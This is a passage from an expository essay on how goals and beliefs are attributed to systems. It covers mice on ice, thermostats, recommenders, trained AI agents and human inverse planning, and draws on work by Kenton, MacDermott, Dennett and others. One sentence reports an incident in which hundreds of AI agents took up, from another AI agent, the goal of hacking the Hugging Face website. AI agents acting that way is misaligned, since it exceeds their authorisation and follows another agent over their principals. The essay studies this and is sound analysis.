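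Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor. With probability 0.75 the mouse moves the way it chose, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

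and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese should therefore choose right. But so does a mouse that always chooses right out of habit, and nobody could tell the two apart in this room. Changing the ice and the usual place of the cheese gives four rooms:

| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Cheese-seeker chooses | Habitual mouse chooses |
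|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | right | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | left | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | left | right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | right | right |

Either change on its own separates the mice. Making both changes at once doesn't, because the two reversals cancel out.

The test is fair only if the mouse can find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine placing the mouse in the altered room many times and recording its choice once it has stopped learning. If the ice changed for a single trial without warning, even a mouse that wanted cheese would go the wrong way.

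They use "policy" to mean what the mouse does within one trial. If "policy" instead means how the mouse would respond to every possible history, a mouse that learns has one policy throughout, and the two mice had different policies from the start. The first room didn't produce the histories for which those policies give different responses.

Kenton and colleagues think their test is better than comparing description lengths. A choice between left and right takes only one bit to describe, so a goal can't shorten the description much. The comparison also uses only what a system actually does, so it can wrongly classify something accidentally optimal, like the rock, as an agent.

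But the test distinguishes goals from habits, and a state-change rule doesn't have to be a habit. The rule "choose whichever direction has led to cheese more often" also predicts the cheese-seeker's choice in all four rooms. An observer who knows this rule doesn't need the goal to predict the mouse's choices. The goal is useful to an observer who doesn't know how the mouse learns, because it predicts the same choices.

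### Finding out what the mouse wants

A mouse that changes its behaviour might want the cheese, or it might want to be on the right-hand square. To find out which, Kenton and colleagues would break the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, for example by giving it cheese half the time wherever it ends up. They would then change how slippery the ice is. A mouse that wants only cheese would no longer have any reason to respond to the ice, while one that wants to be on the right-hand square would still have to allow for slipping.

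They also check that the behaviour changes because of its effects. Suppose the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes. A cheese-seeker would then have no reason to choose differently when the cheese moves, but a pointer that swings towards the smell of cheese would keep following it, which shows that the pointer was never moving in order to get the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure based on these checks finds the right agents and goals, but only under strong assumptions. Every agent must choose the best available option in every situation, which real animals would often fail to do, and must not switch between equally good options for no reason. The experimenter must also be able to impose any deterministic relationship between the variables.

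The answer also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model leaves out the cheese, the procedure will identify the mouse's goal as being in a certain position. MacDermott and colleagues add that someone has to label certain variables as the mechanisms that agents can respond to. They show that the procedure finds an agent in a model with these labels but not in essentially the same model without them.

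### The thermostat and its designer

A thermostat connected to a cooler instead of a heater still follows its old rule, so it is not an agent by this test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent.

They say the same about reinforcement learning. Training a system in a different environment would usually produce a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent. The trained system usually doesn't, because its policy no longer changes. By the same reasoning, if a plumber chose the rock to fit the pipe, the plumber and the rock together would count as an agent.

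Including the designer in the explanation changes what we can predict from the goal. We can use the designer's goal to predict what the next model of thermostat will be like if heaters change, but we need the current thermostat's rule to predict what it will do tonight. Some trained systems also respond to new information after training has finished. For example, a language model can read that two controls have been swapped, but an experimenter has to test whether it then uses them correctly.

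The choice of system boundary also matters in practice. Some researchers proposed that a content recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, hoping to remove any incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the user model comes from. If engineers build it from data on how people responded to past recommendations, then a change in how recommendations affect opinions will change the predicted clicks, and so the recommendations. The system as a whole then adapts to its own influence on people, which Kenton and colleagues treat as a sign that this influence is goal-directed. Their argument doesn't apply if the predictions come from a source that doesn't reflect this influence.

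### A score instead of a verdict

MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness by degree, so their measure can describe a mouse that goes to the cheese most of the time, which a yes-or-no test cannot. A mouse that reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 nats, which is how much better its choices can be predicted from the goal than by a coin toss. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness because they base their predictions on the most random policy for each level of success, which assumes nothing beyond the goal and that level.

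In this example, getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. For a single choice like this, the most random policies give each action a probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where $U$ is the action's expected utility and $\beta$ measures competence. Fitting the mouse's behaviour requires

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}} = 0.8, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta = \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

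If the cheese were worth 2 and missing it −2, the best value of $\beta$ would be half as large and the score would stay the same. This is useful because the units of utility are arbitrary.

To exclude goals that only repeat the system's own actions, MacDermott and colleagues let the investigator restrict goals to other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. For the same reason, they say it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

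They tried the measure on a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right one without stepping onto a cliff that runs along the top row. Wind sometimes blows it an extra square towards the cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and calculated the best policy each time. They then scored each policy against the goal it was optimal for, and against the best-fitting goal that a neural network could find:

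| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual goal | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The search for a goal doesn't always find the best one, which is why its score is lower in the first row. A larger goal is generally easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was trying to. The best policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a goal made up of only those squares fits the behaviour better than the goal that actually produced it. An experimenter could tell the two goals apart by blocking the nearest squares and seeing whether the system learns to go to the others.

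Calculating the measure doesn't involve making such changes. MacDermott and colleagues accept that it applies only to the situations in which the investigator observed the system. They also accept that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them to different parts of the environment. In the first icy room, the cheese-seeker and the habitual mouse both get the highest possible score, $\ln 2$ (about 0.69).

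The mice's scores differ if we calculate them over two rooms together. Suppose half the trials take place in a room where the cheese is usually on the right and half in a room where it is usually on the left, and both mice can tell which room they are in. The cheese-seeker still scores 0.69. The habitual mouse now gets the cheese half the time on average, and the most random way to do that is to toss a coin. The goal of getting cheese therefore predicts the habitual mouse's behaviour no better than chance, so that mouse scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues suggest extending their measure to deliberate changes of this kind, but leave that for later work.

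### No cheese, a black hole and two mice

The philosophers Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard object to this measure in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They first imagine the same grid without cheese. Every way of moving is then equally good for getting cheese, so nobody can distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering at random. The same is true of a stone that "craves" cheese but can't move. In their third example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes.

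The original paper already deals with the first two examples. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in the grid without cheese, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed there. This is correct, but it is a problem only if a score of zero means the mouse doesn't want cheese. MacDermott and colleagues say that the score measures evidence, and that a system can have a goal without giving evidence of it, as a mouse might in a room without cheese.

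Rajcic and Søgaard think the black hole may be a harder case, because the mouse's choice does affect its path. They say the answer depends on how we formalise the example. If all that matters is falling in, every policy has the same expected utility, because the mouse is certain to succeed. The most random policy that achieves this is a coin toss, so the score is again zero. If the route also matters, the mouse can affect how well it does, and the score can be above zero.

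It is harder to decide how precisely to state a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese or any piece? Would it accept mozzarella? Does it want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later? Any goal can be made more specific by adding a condition, and if that condition has held in every trial so far, both versions fit equally well. An experimenter can test a particular condition, for example by offering mozzarella, but there is always another to test, so no finite set of experiments will settle on a single goal. Rules have the same problem, since a rule observed only in dry weather might not hold in the rain.

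Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice looking for the same cheese. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, the other may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. To predict either mouse, we have to consider what it expects of the other and what it thinks the other expects of it. The calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and the usual methods for simplifying them require assumptions about whether the mice are cooperating.

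They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because the result always depends on the investigator's model. Their examples do show that there is no single score for "how goal-directed this mouse is". But once we fix the variables, the possible goals and the environment, the score no longer depends on who calculates it. Similarly, the experimenter chooses which of the four icy rooms to build but doesn't control which way the mouse goes in them.

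### When a group counts as one agent

The choice of variables can also affect how many agents there are. Actor-critic systems in reinforcement learning have two parts. The critic aims only to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor aims only to take actions that the critic rates highly. The whole system seems to aim at reward, although neither part does.

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove that a model with a single reward-maximising agent faithfully simplifies a one-step version of the two-part system. Each change to the detailed model that the simplification covers has a corresponding change to the simple model that leads to the same results. We can therefore describe the system correctly as two agents or as one.

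They also point out that this approach becomes trivial if we allow any utility function, because everything counts as an agent under a constant one. Such a description never makes a false prediction, but only because it makes no real predictions. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two situations.

This excludes the rock but not a river that changes course after a landslide. The river behaves differently in two situations, and any course is optimal if the utility is always the same. A theorist who wants to exclude the river too also has to restrict which utility functions count.

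Jørgensen and colleagues then tested how well a group's goal predicts its behaviour after a change. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Citizens benefit from some pollution in their own country, but total world pollution harms them. Each country votes on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with its own goal.

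The table gives the average error, summed over the five countries. The baseline is a prediction that pollution will stay as it was before the change.

| How the country decides | Error when treating countries as agents | Error when predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, in which people pay for the costs their votes impose on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median of the citizens' choices | 0.142 | 1.248 |
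| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating a country as an agent works very well under two of the voting systems, but is worse than useless under the third. The predictions also depend on a neural network, which the researchers trained to work out how each change in the citizens' preferences would alter their country's goal. A statement such as "the country wants less pollution" is more useful if we also know how its citizens' views turn into policy.

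### Bad planners in every environment

Observing a system in more environments doesn't help us tell its goals from its mistakes. The mouse that chose right, left, left and right in the four icy rooms may want cheese and choose well, as we naturally assume, or it may hate cheese and always choose the worst option. Both descriptions predict the same choice in every possible room. Kenton and colleagues rule out the second by assuming that agents choose the best option.

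Armstrong and Mindermann show how general this problem is by imagining an observer who already knows a person's complete policy and environment. For any reward function, some planner turns it into exactly that policy, so even unlimited observation can't rule out any reward function by itself. If we also knew that the person always acted optimally, watching them in a wide enough range of environments would largely reveal their reward function.

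A preference for simple explanations doesn't help either, because the cheese-hating mouse takes about as long to describe as the cheese-loving one. The problem could have serious consequences for anyone trying to help the person. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, whatever the helper does, the helper falls short under some reward function by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. The helper can't rule out that reward function, because the person's behaviour is compatible with all of them.

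People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann call the shared assumptions behind these judgements normative assumptions, and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. But people don't always agree. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

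Like most impossibility results, this one depends on how much it allows. It allows any planner, even one that is perfectly competent at achieving the opposite of what it wants. One way to learn how someone plans is to give them a goal we already know. For example, we could pay people for correct answers, record the kinds of mistakes they make, and assume they make similar mistakes when pursuing goals we don't know. This still assumes that they want the money and that their mistakes carry over between tasks, but that is much weaker than assuming perfect rationality, and researchers testing AI systems assume it too.

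### Tests on trained AI systems

In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) describes a pizza-delivery drone. If its map wrongly marks a highway as the destination, the drone will put the pizza down in traffic even though its goal is harmless. To predict what a system will do in a new setting, we need to know its model of the environment as well as its goal.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that the environment model can leave the prediction open even if we know the system's goal and it always acts on it perfectly. They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how well each works for patients like those in its training, where 40 per cent have raised blood pressure. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which raises everyone's blood pressure.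 (In the example this counts as an improvement.) The researchers construct two models of how the treatments work. Both match the training data perfectly, but they disagree about the new patients:

| | Success with treatment 0 | Success with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

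An AI that had learned the first model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and one that had learned the second would choose treatment 0. We could not tell from their earlier behaviour which model either one had learned. The training data don't show what would happen to the 60 per cent of patients with lower blood pressure if their blood pressure rose, and the two models make different predictions about this.

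If the gap is smaller, prediction may be possible. Suppose instead that 90 per cent of the training patients had raised blood pressure. Of all the training patients, 80 per cent had raised blood pressure and would recover with treatment 1, but only 30 per cent had raised blood pressure and would recover with treatment 0. Whatever happens to the remaining 10 per cent, treatment 1 will help at least 80 per cent of the new patients and treatment 0 at most 40 per cent, so we can be sure that the AI will choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition for when an observer can rule out a decision this way. They also prove that an observer can't infer from an AI's behaviour alone whether it believes its decisions are fair or harmful.

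An experimenter testing a real system also has to consider whether it can do the task. Suppose a trained system has always walked to an exit on the right of a room, and it still goes right after the experimenter moves the exit to the left. It may have learned only to go right, or it may have the goal of reaching the exit but be unable to see where the exit is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore begins with standard tests of what an agent can do. It then changes the agent's environment in controlled ways and sets tasks with several goals, to see whether goal-directed behaviour carries over.

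Rajcic and Søgaard describe another method from 2025, by Everitt and colleagues, which also separates ability from willingness. Everitt's team first estimates a system's abilities in controlled tasks. They then work out the best that a system with those abilities could do on a larger task, and compare this with what it actually does. Such a method might show that the system in the room can find exits when asked, and poor eyesight would then no longer explain why it went right.

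If the system follows the exit to the left, that eliminates the rule "go right" but not the rule "go to the green door". The experimenter can then paint the door another colour to test that second rule. Each change tests particular rules and goals against each other, so how much the result shows depends on which alternatives the experimenter considered.

The goals of AI agents that take instructions can change from one task to the next while the trained network stays the same. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face. The goal came from another AI agent. An objective function that left out the instructions would be a poor guide to how such agents behave. Similarly, MacDermott and colleagues' measure captures the full goal-directedness of a system that follows instructions only if the instruction is one of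 the variables the system's goal can depend on.

Researchers can also look inside a system for signs of a goal, which might let them predict what it will do in settings they can't test. Rajcic and Søgaard tried this with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two classification tasks. They trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, and it did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can pursue the same goal in such different ways that the goal leaves no common trace. But sorting points into two groups differs greatly from pursuing a goal in a changing environment, and signs of a goal may be easier to find in a network's activity than in its weights.

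The 2026 evaluation of language model agents combines behavioural tests with probes of the agents' internal representations. A pattern of activity that a probe matches to the exit's location might still play no part in the agent's decisions. To check, an experimenter could alter the pattern without moving the exit and see whether the agent heads for the location that matches the altered pattern.

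## What this means for the intentional stance

Dennett thinks we are free to take the intentional stance towards anything, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact. If success only meant finding some goal and some environment model for which the behaviour is optimal, the stance would succeed with everything, because McGregor and colleagues proved that every system has such an interpretation. So "we can treat it as a rational agent" is as true of a lectern as of a person, and we learn nothing about either from it unless we add a further condition.

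*AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses this choice in terms of interpretationism, the view that whether a system has beliefs is closely tied to whether we can interpret it as having them. On pure interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs if we can interpret it that way. Supplemented interpretationism also requires certain background conditions to hold. The theorem makes the pure view very hard to accept, because on that view lecterns would have contradictory beliefs. Every policy is optimal in the doom environment, where success is impossible, so every system would believe that its efforts are hopeless. Every deterministic system would also believe that it is certain to succeed if it continues as it is.

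Dennett adds the condition that attributing beliefs and desires to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. This excludes the lectern, but it means that whether a system has beliefs and desires depends on the observer. An engineer with a chess program's code and a fast computer can predict its moves exactly, and Nozick's Martians could do the same with people. We must then either accept that the program stops having beliefs when the engineer observes it, or specify which observer counts.

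We could instead require a certain internal structure, so that a system has beliefs only if some of its parts function as beliefs. Whether it has beliefs would then depend on the system alone. But we would have to say which structures qualify, and we might turn out to be wrong in thinking that people we have known for years have beliefs.

According to *AI Wellbeing*, a simple reinforcement learning agent could have beliefs under the less demanding theories of the philosophers Stalnaker and Marcus. It would only have to respond to changes in its environment in ways that promote its goals. We can't apply this condition without already knowing what those goals are.

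### Four choices that make up a frame

Another option is to accept that there is no answer until we have made certain choices, which *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by Abel and colleagues, calls a reference frame. The paper starts from a 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. It argues that before we can check any of these conditions, we must make a choice that the system doesn't determine.

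The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person using a stick, which we can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Where we draw the boundary also affects what we say about the thermostat with a lamp under its sensor. We say that the thermostat has misjudged the room's temperature if we count the sensor as part of it, and that it has responded correctly to a misleading signal if we count the sensor as part of the surroundings.

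To decide whether a system is the source of its action, we need to choose which causes to include. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the energy comes from the ball, whereas a bird flaps its wings with its own energy. Abel and colleagues rely here on Kenton and colleagues' finding that a causal model can contain an agent under one choice of variables and none under another.

The triviality problem is that we can attribute a goal to anything. A rock, for example, could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We therefore need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, such as a preference for simple or useful goals.

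Whether a system adapts also depends on what counts as adaptation. Suppose a system always gives the same response to the same input. If any change in output counts, it adapts whenever a new input changes its output, but if the way it responds must change, it never adapts. Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the frame because all four conditions for agency do. Their argument is informal, and they leave a proof and a mathematical definition of a frame to later work.

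### Whether frames make agency arbitrary

Velocity also depends on a frame, but it is not arbitrary. On a train travelling at 30 metres per second, a passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second relative to the carriage is moving at 31 relative to the ground. Once we choose a frame, measurement determines the velocity, and we can convert the carriage figure into the ground figure by adding 30.

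Agency is like velocity in that a mouse's behaviour determines its score for goal-directedness once the investigator has chosen a model. But there is no general rule for converting a verdict about agency in one frame into a verdict in another, as there is for velocity, though Jørgensen and colleagues' simplification of two agents into one does something similar in a special case.

A frame for agency also differs more deeply from a frame in physics, because it includes standards for what counts as a meaningful goal and as real adaptation. A frame in physics sets what speed is measured against, but not what counts as fast. Calling something an agent is therefore more like calling it fast than like saying it moves at 31 metres per second. A train can be fast compared with other trains and slow compared with aircraft, and both statements are objectively true, but somebody has to choose the comparison.

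Having to make these choices doesn't make them arbitrary, although Abel and colleagues call them that. One standard for adaptation is whether a thermostat's output varies with temperature, and the other is whether its rule changes over time. The thermostat meets the first but not the second, so the disagreement disappears once we say which standard we are using. Facts can also rule out a frame. A causal model that leaves out the wrecking ball can't predict what happens to the wall if the crane operator goes home, so it is a worse model for anyone interested in the wall.

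Following Dennett, Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. The choice would then depend on both our questions and the evidence, so it would be partly up to us but not arbitrary.

### Beliefs and goals come in pairs

Even after we fix a frame, we need to know either a system's beliefs or its goals before we can infer the other from its behaviour. Suppose a thermostat closes its switch at 66 degrees. It seems to want a warmer room if we assume it believes that closing the switch warms the room, and a colder one if we assume it believes that closing the switch cools the room.

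*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad. When a dog is near unattended food, we can safely assume that it wants the food, so its actions are evidence of what it believes. With AI agents, researchers are often unsure about both goals and beliefs, which leaves only the actions to reason from. The paper adds that many similar beliefs may lead to identical predictions, and that there may be no fact about which of them a system has. It concludes that there may be a limit to how specific we can be about a system's beliefs, not that those beliefs are meaningless.

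McGregor and colleagues build this dependence into their mathematics, because a teleo-environment combines the attributed beliefs with the attributed goal. They let both the environment and the goal vary, whereas researchers who infer rewards from behaviour usually take the environment as given and look for the goal.

### Beliefs that update as if the goal were still ahead

McGregor and colleagues prove that if we attribute beliefs to a system today, we can always attribute updated versions of them tomorrow. We update them by Bayes's rule, using the system's latest action and sensor reading, but unusually, we also have to assume that the system has not yet reached its goal, even if it has.

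Their example shows why. A system wants to succeed at least once and never learns whether it has. On the first step it succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters environment X. Otherwise it enters environment Y. In X it has to take action A to succeed again, and in Y it has to take action B to succeed at all. Its sensors can't tell X from Y. If the right action always works, the second step looks like this:

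| Second action | Chance of success on the second step | Chance of at least one success overall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 |

The system should choose B. If it is in X, it has already succeeded, so its choice matters only if it is in Y, and it should act as if it were certain of being there. In the same way, a lost hiker who doesn't know whether anyone heard their distress call should keep signalling as if nobody had.

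An observer who used Bayes's rule in the ordinary way would still give X a probability of 0.9, because the sensor reading is the same in both environments. A system with that belief and the goal of succeeding from now on would choose A. If we also assume that the first step didn't succeed, X becomes impossible, so the system "believes" that it is in Y, and B is the rational choice. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering, where filtering means updating beliefs step by step about something that changes over time. The attributed belief depends on the attributed goal, even though the goal is not evidence of which environment the system is in.

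But we can describe the same behaviour with ordinary updating. McGregor and colleagues show that we can change the environment we attribute to the system so that only the first success counts. This leaves the chance of succeeding at least once unchanged for every policy. The system now gives X a probability of 0.9, but believes there is nothing left to gain in X, so action A is worthless. Action B has a 0.1 chance of success, so the system again chooses B.

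So we can describe the system either as certain that it isn't in X or as 90 per cent confident that it is, and both descriptions imply the same actions, now and later. If behaviour is our only evidence, we can't tell how likely the system thinks X is.

The need to assume failure arises because a second success adds no value under this framework's goals. McGregor and colleagues expect the mathematics to be somewhat different for a system that adds up rewards.

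The theorem can also fail for systems with limited memory. In one example, a system must take a special opening action and then copy each sensor reading it receives. It has just enough memory states to copy every reading, but it must use one for the opening action, so it copies one reading fewer. This is the best its memory allows over the whole task. After the opening action, however, a system with the same amount of memory could do better by using all its states for copying. We can explain the system's whole pattern of behaviour by its goal and its limits, but we can't always describe it as a rational believer that revises its beliefs at each step.

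### Attributing beliefs to internal states

We might hope to get a more definite answer from the system's internal states. In 1970, Conant and Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it. Virgo and colleagues point out that Conant and Ashby's theorem shows only that some good regulators are models. They prove a version that covers every good regulator, but with a different idea of a model. In their version, an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them in response to its sensors.

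Bennett's thermostat shows how an observer's standards affect these beliefs. We can list every combination of switch position and room temperature from which the room will stay within an acceptable range for ever. We then interpret each switch position as the belief that the room is at one of the temperatures listed with it. In the room that warms or cools by one degree per step, this gives:

| Temperatures the observer accepts | Belief when the switch is closed | Belief when the switch is open |
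|---|---|---|
| 66 to 70 | Between 66 and 69 | Between 67 and 70 |
| 60 to 75 | Between 60 and 74 | Between 61 and 75 |

The thermostat is the same in both rows, but a more tolerant observer attributes vaguer beliefs to it. Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence and say that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system.

The beliefs can also be trivial. A paperweight keeps papers in place and has only one internal state, so we can only attribute to it a belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues treat simple robots that perform tasks without any apparent model of the world in the same way. The theorem holds for these robots, but it doesn't show that they contain anything we would ordinarily call a model.

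Biehl and Virgo set a stricter test. They assume we know exactly how the system's internal states change, and assign each internal state a probability distribution over hidden states of the world. Every change of internal state then has to agree with Bayes's rule, and every action has to be optimal given the current belief and the attributed reward.

Their machine for Sondik's problem passes this test. When its internal number $m$ is 0, we interpret it as certain that the world is in hidden state 2. It takes action 1, after which both hidden states are equally likely. A sensor reading of 2 has probability 0.8 in hidden state 1 and 0.4 in hidden state 2. By Bayes's rule, the new probability of hidden state 1 is

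$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = \frac{2}{3},$$

and the machine's own rule does move $m$ from 0 to 2/3. If it had moved to 0.6, this interpretation would have failed.

Dennett asks whether the intentional stance improves our predictions, but Biehl and Virgo ask only whether an interpretation is consistent. The beliefs it attributes don't have to be correct, and the hidden states and rewards don't have to exist outside the interpretation. Even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation in which its internal states influence the hidden states.

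This freedom brings back the triviality problem. We can return to Bennett's thermostat and imagine a phantom switch somewhere in the world that always matches the real one. We interpret a closed switch as certainty that the phantom switch is closed, and an open switch as certainty that it is open. If we also suppose that every temperature reading is equally likely and moves the phantom switch exactly as it moves the real one, the belief always updates correctly. We then give the thermostat a point for heating when the phantom switch is closed and for not heating when it is open. The thermostat now passes Biehl and Virgo's test, even though its beliefs have nothing to do with the room's temperature.

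The same trick works for any deterministic machine with finitely many possible inputs. It is an internal version of the utility function that rewards a system for following its own rule. So knowing the internal states eliminates many interpretations, but not artificial ones.

Biehl and Virgo say they made their assumptions for precision, not because the assumptions are realistic for living organisms. They also require exact Bayesian updating, so an animal that updates its beliefs only roughly would fail the test.

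### Better attributions and the form of a belief

McGregor and colleagues say that their framework doesn't rank attributions, so it lacks a crucial part of Dennett's view, that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that an attribution's advantage over others is related to limits on a system's memory and computation. This would fit the cases in earlier sections where a goal was useful mainly because nobody could carry out the longer calculation.

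McGregor and colleagues also give no account of the form in which a system holds a belief. In their example, a person believes that a jar holds seven biscuits but has no belief about whether that number squared is 49. The two claims are true in exactly the same situations, so the framework can't distinguish believing one from believing the other. But a person who knows there are seven biscuits might need a moment to answer a question about the square, and might get it wrong. McGregor and colleagues think that explaining such delays and errors would require describing how the system processes information. Simon and other defenders of state-change rules rely on the same kinds of detail.

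### How people infer goals from movement

People rarely notice that so many interpretations are possible. They see someone cross a street and know where that person is going. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people infer others' goals by assuming that they act roughly rationally and working backwards from their actions.

In these models, moving takes effort, and an agent usually but not always takes the route to its goal that requires the least effort. The probability of an action $a$ given a goal $g$ is proportional to $e^{\beta Q(a,g)}$, where $Q$ is minus the expected effort of taking that action and then continuing to the goal. The agent makes fewer mistakes when $\beta$ is larger. Bayes's rule is then used to calculate the probability of each goal from the observed movements.

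For example, suppose an agent can only go up or right. Going up has a value one unit higher than going right if the agent is heading for A, and one unit lower if it is heading for B. With $\beta = 2$, the agent goes up with probability 0.88 if it is heading for A and 0.12 if it is heading for B. If both goals were equally likely at first, one step up raises the probability of A to 0.88, and a second step up with the same difference in value raises it to 0.98.

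In the first experiment, 16 participants watched 99 short animations of a circle moving around a 17-by-9 grid. The grid contained three possible goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap. Each animation paused before the circle reached a goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the circle had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw between one and four complete paths and predicted which of two routes the same figure would take from a new starting point.

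Baker and colleagues compared three models of goals with a simple rule of thumb. The table gives the average correlation between each one's predictions and people's ratings, in a test designed to avoid rewarding a model merely for being more flexible:

| What the observer assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
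| A final goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is whatever the last step was towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb does almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, so most of those judgements don't require reasoning about plans. It fails in a few cases. If the circle went round a wall when it could have taken a shortcut through the gap to B, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the circle's latest steps fitted both goals equally well. The rule of thumb doesn't take the earlier detour into account, so it gives the two goals about equal ratings.

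The third experiment is closer to the triviality problem. Baker and colleagues point out that infinitely many goals fit any path, and that we can fit a path as closely as we like by adding enough stops to the goal. People added a stop only when the evidence was strong, for instance when the circle made a large detour through the same square from several starting points. The model that allows stops behaves similarly because it starts by giving complicated goals a lower probability. The model with a changeable goal did badly because it treated each detour as a change of goal, and so predicted further random changes.

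People also seemed to choose a suitable kind of goal for each task. In all three experiments, the model that best matched their ratings was also the one that made the observed paths most probable.

These results help explain why people usually agree about an agent's goals even when its behaviour fits many possible ones. People share assumptions about which goals are likely and how agents pursue them. But we can't tell from the experiments whether those assumptions are true of the things people observe. The researchers told participants that the circles were intelligent aliens and, in the first two experiments, that the aliens were moving towards goals. The participants made sensible inferences, but the circles had no goals because they were shapes on a screen, moving along paths the researchers had chosen.

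The models also assume that the agent knows its whole environment, so its beliefs are always true and only its goal has to be inferred. Baker and colleagues made this assumption partly because inferring beliefs and goals together is much harder to compute. Their results therefore show how people infer a goal when the beliefs are fixed, which is the easier part of the problem.

### Prediction, patterns and inner states

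The theorem that every system has an interpretation does not undermine the intentional stance as a method of prediction. Dennett's predictor decides what a system believes and desires before predicting what it will do, whereas McGregor and colleagues start with the complete policy, which leaves nothing to predict. Suppose we predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the position on the board. If someone built the program to lose, our predictions will soon fail. Some other goal would fit its moves, but we can't identify that goal just from knowing that it exists.

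Dennett's claim that the stance reveals real patterns also survives, provided that we say what we are comparing. The doom environment fits every system's behaviour but doesn't make any of it easier to describe, so it reveals no pattern. The goal of winning does reveal a pattern in a good chess program's moves, because it makes them easier to describe than listing them would. Virgo and colleagues similarly argue that the observer chooses an interpretation, but the patterns in the system's dynamics that make it possible are real. We can't interpret a paperweight with one internal state as changing its mind. Several interpretations can fit the same real pattern, though, as the two accounts of the system in X or Y do, so we can't work out which beliefs a system has just from the fact that the pattern is real.

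A claim about inner states needs evidence that the intentional stance doesn't provide. One Go program might search for good moves while another looks them up in an enormous table, but if they always make the same moves, someone taking the stance would treat them alike. The phantom switch shows that a consistent interpretation isn't enough even for a thermostat. To argue that the closed switch represents a cold room, we would at least want to know that cold normally closes it, and that the heater stays off in a cold room if we hold the switch open. These are facts about the thermostat's state-change rule and its connection to the room, which the intentional stance allows a predictor to ignore.
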